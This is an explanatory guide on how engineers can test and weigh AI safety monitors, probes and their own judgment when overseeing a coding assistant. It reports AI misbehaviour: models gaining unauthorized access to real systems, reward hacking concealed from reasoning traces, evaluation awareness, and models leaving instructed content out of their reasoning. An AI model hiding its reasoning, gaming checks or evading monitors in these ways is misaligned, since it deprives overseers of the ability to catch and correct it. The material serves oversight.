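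A monitor that reads the reasoning trace can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor that read both actions and reasoning missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but 23% in harder ones. These monitors are weakest when the actions look harmless, because they must then rely mainly on what the model wrote in its trace.

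Probes don't depend on the model's wording. To build one, researchers collect the activations a model produces in known bad cases and in harmless ones, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are the fitted weights and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those in the bad cases. But if all the bad examples happened to be about money, the probe may detect talk of money. Researchers fit each probe to a particular model and kind of behavior, so probes have no general error rate, and a published figure for one is little guide to another. Even a good probe needs refitting when the developer replaces the model.

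Some of these instruments record facts, such as a log of every file the assistant opened, while others make judgments, such as an AI monitor that reads the log and flags the run as suspicious. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking AI-produced research, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests not far below, and both human and model judgment in the bottom band. The ranking concerns scientific results, but it is a useful warning for overseers. An AI monitor deserves more trust than the engineer's impression only if it has made fewer errors on the same kind of case.

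### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial that equipment has to pass before anyone relies on it. For a monitor of the coding assistant, the engineer could proceed as follows:

1. List everything the assistant does and check that the monitor receives all of it.
2. Collect known bad cases, both past incidents and staged ones, and count the misses.
3. Run the monitor on ordinary work and count the false alarms. Someone has to read what it flags, since ordinary work may contain bad cases that nobody has found yet.
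4. Choose the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and then confirm the error rates on fresh cases.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model or its tasks change.
6. Compare the monitor's misses with those of a second instrument.

The first step is to check that the instrument covers all the relevant data, even if this seems too obvious to need a test. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and when Anthropic scanned them in August, it found a fourth incident. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts coverage first among the claims that an independent evaluator should check inside an AI company, ahead of whether the monitors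 would detect a rogue system and whether the monitors are trustworthy.

A perfect result on a few bad cases shows little about a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 20 bad cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, after *n* bad cases without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1%, the engineer needs about 300 bad cases without a miss. Most organizations have never had 300 incidents, so the engineer will have to stage most of these cases.

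Staged cases are often too easy. The same monitor that missed 23% of the harder cases had looked nearly flawless on the standard ones. The engineer should therefore ask a capable colleague to prepare some of the cases. The engineer should also report the miss rates for easy and hard cases separately, because a combined rate mostly reflects the share of hard cases in the set.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes a large sample too. If an instrument raises ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs, its observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over 100,000 harmless runs, that would mean between about 500 and 1,800 false alarms, and a team might be able to review 500 but not 1,800.

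A second instrument helps only if it fails on different cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 bad runs. If their failures are unrelated, they will both miss only about one run (10% of 10% of the 100). If they fail for the same reason, they will miss the same 10, and the second monitor will add only false alarms. The engineer can check this by giving the second monitor the 10 runs the first one missed. It is a real cross-check if it catches nine of them, but probably not if it catches only one or two.

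Shared causes of failure are likely in practice. Monika_j and Hobbhahn write that companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may have the same blind spots as the system it watches. Ding and colleagues cite a chemistry project in which GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. It is safer to pair instruments that read different things, such as a file log and a reasoning monitor. Anthropic researchers studying covert sabotage by AI models apply the same idea. They treat the reasoning transcript with caution and also look at how the model behaved in similar runs and in runs where they changed part of the setup.

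### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the assistant completes 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad runs, or 90, and falsely flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. The engineer receives 1,089 alarms, and only 8.3% of them are real.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (0.001 in the example), *c* is the share of bad cases the monitor catches (0.9) and *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags (0.01).

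The share of this monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common bad runs are. In an acceptance test with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, 99% of its alarms would be real. When bad runs are rare, the share is lower than the 90% or so that people often expect from these error rates. The engineer should carry over only the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from such a test, and recalculate the share of real alarms using the base rate expected in actual use.

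An alarm raises the chance that a run is bad from 0.1% to 8.3%, even though 11 in 12 alarms are false. Of the 98,911 runs without an alarm, only 10 are bad. An engineer who ignored the monitor because its alarms are usually false would let 90 bad runs through, while one who treated each alarm as proof would wrongly undo 999 good runs.

Following a monitor's alarm means investigating it. The alarm shows the engineer where to look, but the engineer still has to open the log or read the code. A pilot who sees a bank on the attitude indicator can simply level the wings, because the indicator measures the aircraft's attitude to within a small error. How much the engineer's own impression should count during the investigation is a separate question.

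The threshold determines how much investigating there is to do. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 of 100 | 100 | 41% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Low | 98 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

If the engineer lowers the threshold from high to medium, the monitor catches 20 more bad runs but raises 919 more alarms, so each extra catch takes about 46 reviews. If the engineer lowers it one more level, each extra catch takes about 500 reviews. That might be worthwhile if a bad run could expose every customer's card details, but absurd if it could only misalign a button. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms at the medium threshold already takes 272 hours.

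A second, unrelated check can reduce the number of alarms to review. If another instrument with the same error rates examines the 1,089 flagged runs, it will flag 81 of the bad ones and about 10 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms will be real. It will also miss nine bad runs that the first instrument caught.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts after finding a fourth incident. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four was reassuring, but four cases are a small test, since a search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the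 time.

### Where the comparison with flight breaks down

Developers can accidentally train an AI model to produce good readings without the good behavior those readings are supposed to indicate. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score, so this can happen when a measurement contributes to the score. Aircraft instruments don't have this problem, because an aircraft doesn't learn to make its attitude indicator show level flight while it is banking.

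In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

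An overseer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But if the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 for every 100 shortcuts at the start to 46 out of 126 at the end. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although two small runs aren't enough to show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so a reasoning monitor would have remained useful, but it would have missed many more shortcuts than before.

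Developers may create this problem even without penalizing the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models with a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behavior. To their surprise, the models learned to exploit the tests while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. So an assurance that nobody trained the model against the monitor is useful, but it doesn't replace the acceptance test.

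Training a model to win human approval has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after such training. An AI monitor that judges the same polished text may well make the same mistakes, in which case an engineer gains little by trusting it over intuition. The engineer can ask the developer which measurements influenced training, including the choice between candidate versions of the model, and give more weight to an instrument that influenced neither.

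A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator looks for this in the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

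Cheema complains that Anthropic does not report how the recognition changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction, so the 43% is not an error rate. The obvious worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but it might also behave worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

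This uncertainty makes good test results hard to interpret. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when Anthropic and UK AISI examined them after the cybersecurity incident, but the two disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether training had improved or the models were aware of being tested. The low count of bad actions fits both explanations, and an overseer deciding how much access to give a newer model would want to know which is right.

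Testers can measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running the same case twice, once with signs that it is a test and once without. If the behavior is the same, recognition matters little for that kind of case. Records of real work also help, since a model has less reason to treat ordinary tasks as tests. But these records contain few bad cases, so the overseer needs far more of them.

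### Reasoning traces are becoming weaker evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' reasoning traces alongside other methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. It could end if models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read, or if they can control what they write and so might leave out the part that matters.

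Models' ability to reason without writing out their working has grown quickly. UK AISI tested this with mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning to misuse a database. Still, a harmful plan is often simpler than a 40-minute competition problem.

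Evidence on the second ability has also become less comforting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the limitation as reassuring. By December, UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out of their reasoning what testers told them to omit, though they still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

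Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been an exception since its release. Cheng points out that it controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at first because the benchmark did not exist yet. Anyone who relied on its reasoning traces in the meantime was using an instrument with an untested weakness.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces the two abilities to different parts of a model's development. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. Some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and so does lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

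perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in a text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has one of 1.

Developers aim for lower perplexity in the first and longest stage of training. If lower perplexity also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, ordinary progress will make reasoning traces less informative, even if no developer makes a mistake like the one in Google's training run. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought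 monitorability* and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model cannot learn to satisfy a monitor's verdict. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons, and monitoring improved in all three. In other models, both reasoning monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses. It is not yet known whether this would offset the trend in the largest models. The improvement in both instruments also suggests that they can depend on some of the same information, so an overseer should check whether they miss the same cases before counting them as separate instruments.

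UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. A trace that describes a plan to get around a restriction is still a good reason to investigate, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it was a year ago. This is especially true for short tasks, which a model may now be able to complete without writing down any reasoning.

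## Decide in advance how much weight each judgment gets

An engineer who has scored their own predictions and tested a monitor knows roughly how often each is wrong. When the monitor flags a run that looks fine to the engineer, they still have to decide how much weight to give each judgment. They can do this separately for each run, or set the weights in advance and keep to them. Psychologists have compared these two approaches for about a century, usually with doctors, therapists or parole officials making the case-by-case judgments.

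### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons of expert judgment and statistical prediction in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In what he called the clinical method, an expert reviews the information about a case and forms a judgment. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the information into a prediction, so identical cases always get the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had used both methods to make the same forecasts, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study.

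Formulas can predict better than people without having better data. In one study, a points scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment markedly better than hospital staff did. The scale only added up vague clinical impressions that people had supplied. An overseer's impression of an AI system can go into a formula in the same way.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that a fair comparison gives the judges and the formula the same data and tests the formula on cases that weren't used to build it. In one of their examples, the task was to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 psychiatric patients who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A simple rule adds three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracts two others and diagnoses psychosis if the result is 45 or more. It was right 70% of the time.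 The 29 judges averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

The largest review, William Grove and colleagues' *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the experts' share of wins at no more than 5%. Many comparisons were close to ties, but a formula that only matches an expert still saves the expert's time.

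Fixed weights beat intuition partly because they are consistent. An expert may judge the same case differently on Monday and Friday, or give too much weight to one vivid detail. Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude weights, such as counting every predictor equally, beat intuition when people predict one number from several others. So an engineer who has seen too few bad runs to calculate the best weights can still use equal ones. They could give a run one point each for opening customer data, skipping the tests and changing files outside the task, and review every run with two points or more.

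It is less clear how far this evidence applies to AI oversight. The patients in these studies were similar from year to year, but a formula fitted to one AI model may not suit its successor. Most of the studies also scored overall accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though a miss would be worse for an engineer who could lose every customer's card details.

### The broken leg

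Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor broke a leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but anyone who knew about this one would overrule it. Similarly, the engineer's monitor might flag a run for opening the customer database when the engineer knows the shop's manager asked for a customer list an hour earlier.

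Everyone in the debate accepts that such facts exist. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that when experts can see a formula's answer and override it, they find too many exceptions, and more of their changes are wrong than right. In a study of progressive brain damage, a formula correctly classified 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians correctly classified 58% on their own and 75% when they could also see the formula's result, so they would have done better by copying it.

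The more accurate a formula is, the stronger the evidence needed to overrule it. If a formula is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is wrong in a given case are 1 to 9. Overruling it improves the prediction only if it is more likely wrong than right, so the new fact must be more than nine times as common when the formula fails as when it succeeds. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, but a feeling that the professor seemed tired does not. For a formula that is right 99% of the time, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as common.

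To allow for broken legs without accepting every hunch, an engineer can list acceptable exceptions in advance and require each to rest on a fact that a colleague could check. The manager's written request would qualify, but the assistant's statement that the manager had asked for the list would not, since an assistant that had misused the database might well offer the same excuse.

### Combining an alarm with an impression

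Unlike the cinema formula, a monitor's alarm on a rare problem is usually false, so the engineer can't accept it just because no one has found an exception. The alarm and the engineer's impression both change the chance that a run is bad, and their combined effect is easiest to calculate in odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999.

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of the monitor's signal × likelihood ratio of the overseer's verdict

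A likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears in bad cases than in harmless ones. The monitor in the earlier example flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of harmless ones, so an alarm has a ratio of 90. Silence has a ratio of about 0.10, because the monitor stays silent on 10% of bad runs and 99% of harmless ones. Suppose the engineer's tally shows that they call 60% of bad runs and 20% of harmless ones "bad". Their "bad" has a ratio of 3, and their "fine" has a ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%).

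When an alarm goes off on a run that also looks bad to the engineer, the odds are (1/999) × 90 × 3, or about 0.27. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.27/1.27, or about 21%.

| Monitor | Engineer | Chance that the run is bad | Investigate if the threshold is 1%? | Investigate if the threshold is 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Bad" | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm | "Fine" | 4.3% | Yes | No |
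| Silence | "Bad" | 0.03% | No | No |
| Silence | "Fine" | 0.005% | No | No |

The threshold is the chance of a bad run above which an investigation is worth the time. If an investigation takes 15 minutes and catching a bad run early saves 25 hours of repairs, the threshold is 0.25/25, or 1%. The engineer should then investigate every alarm, whatever their impression. If catching a bad run saves only two and a half hours, the threshold rises to 10%, and whether to investigate depends on their impression.

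Over 100,000 runs, an engineer with the 10% threshold would investigate 254 of the 1,089 alarms and find 54 bad runs. They would dismiss the other 835 and miss 36 bad runs among them. Dismissing those alarms saves 209 hours of reviews but adds 90 hours of repairs, so the engineer saves 119 hours overall. If each missed run took 25 hours to repair instead of 2.5, the repairs would take 900 hours.

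The result also depends on the base rate. If 1 run in 100 were bad, a run that looked fine but set off the alarm would have a 31% chance of being bad, and the engineer's impression would no longer affect the decision even with the 10% threshold.

A better judge would have more influence. The frequent chatbot users whom Russell and colleagues tested on spotting AI-written articles had ratios of about 23 (93% divided by 4%) and 0.07. An engineer that good at recognizing bad runs could dismiss an alarm even with the 1% threshold, because their "fine" would lower the chance of a bad run to about 0.7%. But if the monitor was silent, their "bad" would raise the chance only to about 0.2%. An impression would need a ratio of about 100 to justify investigating a silent run, though a specific fact can easily be that strong. If the engineer sees in the log that the assistant copied customer records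 to an unknown address, they should investigate even if the monitor was silent.

These ratios are imprecise when the tally behind them is small. If the engineer judged 20 staged bad runs and 20 harmless ones, and called 12 of the bad runs and 4 of the harmless ones bad, the calculated ratio is 3, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8. At 1.2, even an alarm on a run that looked bad would fall just short of the 10% threshold. The engineer also has to write down a verdict before learning whether the monitor raised an alarm. Otherwise the alarm influences the verdict and the formula counts it twice. A colleague can arrange this by mixing flagged and unflagged runs and hiding which are which.

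For some decisions, nobody can draw up such a tally. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. Checking the tool's accuracy can't settle whether the hiker trusted it too much, because the problem was asking for the shortest path. Benk and Sokol conclude that matching trust to reliability makes sense for well-defined problems but misleads elsewhere. An engineer can estimate a ratio for "did this run open data that it didn't need?" because two colleagues with the log would usually agree on the answer. The engineer can't estimate one for "is this redesign right for the shop?", so any number given would be falsely precise.

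### When both make the same mistake

The engineer can multiply the two ratios only if the engineer's judgment and the monitor's are conditionally independent. This means the engineer is equally likely to call a bad run "bad" whether or not the monitor flagged it, and the same holds for harmless runs.

Suppose that the monitor and the engineer both react to odd wording in the assistant's reasoning trace. The engineer still calls 60% of all bad runs and 20% of all harmless ones bad. But because the same wording sets off both, the engineer calls 60 of the 90 correctly flagged runs bad, along with 699 of the 999 false alarms. The formula still gives a 21% chance that a run is bad when both are suspicious, but the real chance is 60 in 759, or 7.9%, slightly below the 8.3% for an alarm alone. Flagged runs that look fine to the engineer are slightly more likely to be bad, at 9.1%.

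The same overlap makes the monitor's misses harder to catch. If the engineer's errors were unrelated to the monitor's, the engineer would suspect about six of the ten bad runs that the monitor missed. In this example the engineer suspects none of them, because those runs had no odd wording.

The engineer can correct the calculation by measuring their ratio among flagged runs only. Here it is 67% divided by 70%, or about 0.95, so their impression adds almost no evidence. The measurement requires a fresh set of flagged runs whose true outcomes are known. Reducing the overlap is usually easier, for example by having the engineer read the code while the monitor reads the trace.

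### What happens when people and AI share the work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how the two did together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combination beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 (range 0.07 to 0.39) short of whichever partner was better alone.

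The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One team tested both situations with the same experimental design. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. For classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%.

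Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it. Arithmetic probably contributes too. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be right in about 69% of the cases where they disagreed, so a person who overruled it at random would usually make things worse. The clinicians who departed from the brain-damage formula had the same problem.

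The experiments are old by the standards of AI, and their results varied enormously. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22) but inconclusive, with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to 0.87.

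*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) later tested such a division on a larger scale. An AI model and people recruited online checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the most common one. If that share was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise people decided by majority vote.

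| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People scored lower than the AI overall but higher on the 280 sentences that were hard for it (71.3% versus 60.5%). Those sentences make up about 15% of the total, so dividing the work between people and the AI gained 1.6 points, which is 15% of the 10.8-point difference.

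When the AI gave people only search results and quotations from web pages, individual accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. The overall improvement was then no longer distinguishable from chance.

By a later round, practice had raised people's unassisted accuracy over the whole set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then made no detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in the earlier rounds. The 62% threshold also makes the result look slightly better than it should, because Jain and colleagues chose it from among those that worked best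 on the same sentences.

An overseer could copy the method by letting a monitor settle the clear cases and sending the unclear ones to the engineer. But the method measures confidence only by how consistently the AI gives the same answer. If a polished false report fooled the monitor 50 times out of 50, the monitor would be fully confident, and the engineer would never see the case.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes another fixed division, tested by Swedish radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains,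 but it never cleared a woman by itself.

Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women had cancers appear between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that chance could explain. Together with the detection rates, these rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have made the woman ill. The trial shows that radiologists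 with AI did better than pairs of radiologists, but it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

The different results make more sense given what people had to do in each case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three ways for human oversight to reduce harm, from easiest to hardest: people take over when the AI reaches its limits, people catch its errors, or people rely on it selectively enough that the pair does better than either alone. The people judging hotel reviews had to attempt the hardest of these on every review, with less skill at the task than the AI advising them. In the Google experiment, a rule had already picked out the sentences on which people were better than the AI. The radiologists were experts at the task, and the AI's score mainly determined how much attention they gave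 each mammogram.

### Keeping to the rule when it errs

People tend to abandon a good rule after watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do in their studies. Participants could stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They were more forgiving of similar mistakes by people. In a later study by the same researchers, far more people were willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

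*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found the opposite tendency in people who had not seen any errors. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those told that the same advice came from people moved 30%. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment instead of a stranger's. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and were less accurate as a result.

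Overseers of AI systems have both conditions for aversion. They watch the monitor err, and the alternative is their own judgment. Eleven in 12 of the example monitor's alarms are false even when it works exactly as designed, so an engineer who investigates 20 alarms has an 18% chance of finding nothing at all. After such a run of false alarms, it would be natural to start skipping them. If the engineer has calculated this beforehand, they can tell bad luck from a faulty monitor. Fifty false alarms in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. A written rule for the 1% threshold might be:

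1. Investigate every alarm.
2. Skip an alarm only if a written request from a named colleague explains what the assistant did.
3. Record each skipped alarm, and have someone else check a sample of them every month.
4. After 50 false alarms in a row, test the monitor again. Until then, leave the rule alone.

The engineer can still change the rule, but only on a set date and after reviewing the month's figures. An engineer who changes it in the middle of a tiresome afternoon is judging case by case again.

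### The right to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives overseers of high-risk AI systems a power to override that a fixed rule can't remove. *Article 14* requires that they be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output "in any particular situation", and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

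High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The shop's coding assistant probably isn't one. For high-risk systems, a rule that forbade overriding would be hard to reconcile with the article, but a rule that set a default and let people make exceptions if they gave a written reason for each seems compatible with it.

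The article warns about relying on AI too much but not about overriding it too readily, which is how the clinicians who overruled the brain-damage formula lost accuracy. It does prescribe how to combine judgments for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both people may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

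None of these requirements applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

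## Decide which actions are too fast or too many for human review

Overseers can stop an AI system's bad action only if they notice it in time. Suppose the shop's coding assistant runs 20 commands in each of its 100,000 runs. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each command would need about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Some commands also do their damage within a second. Most of these commands will therefore go unchecked unless the shop uses an instrument to check them.

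### Sorting the actions

The engineer can sort the assistant's actions by how much time there is to decide, how many actions there are, whether anyone can undo the result, and what is lost by stopping a harmless one. The time available and the number of actions determine whether a person can review each one. If the result can be undone, the review can wait until afterwards.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that works partly on this principle. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the assistant can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can restore earlier versions. For most other actions, such as operating system commands and web requests, an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block each one.

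The cost of a wrong stop determines how sure an instrument needs to be before it blocks something. On average, blocking is worthwhile if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

where *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *S* is the cost of stopping a harmless action and *H* is the harm that stopping a bad one prevents. If a bad command takes 25 hours to repair and a wrong block costs the assistant one minute, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1,500), or about 0.07%. The monitor in the earlier example is right in 8.3% of its alarms, which easily justifies a block. But if the only way to stop the assistant were to close the shop, at a cost equal to 25 hours of work, the threshold would be 50% and the same alarm would not be enough.

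Whether an instrument enforces its decisions or only records them can change which instrument is better. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two classifiers that decide which permissions an agent gets for a task. RoBERTa-large, an older language model, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but Haiku left more risk from unnecessary permissions. RoBERTa-large is preferable if the classifier only records its decisions, because its wrong refusals then block nothing. If the classifier enforces them, those tasks fail, and Haiku may be the better choice.

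For the shop, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Time and number | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of a wrong stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a separate copy | Thousands a week | Yes | A short delay | Nobody beforehand; the engineer reviews the finished change |
| Send a file to an outside address | Hundreds a week, each over in a second | No | One retry | The instrument blocks suspect cases by itself |
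| Delete a table of customer orders | A few a year, no hurry | Only from a backup | A few hours' delay | The engineer, even if the instrument raises no alarm |
| Shut the checkout because someone may be copying card numbers | Rare, but every minute counts | The shop can reopen, but nobody can recall stolen numbers | Lost sales | The instrument, if it is accurate enough, until the engineer arrives |

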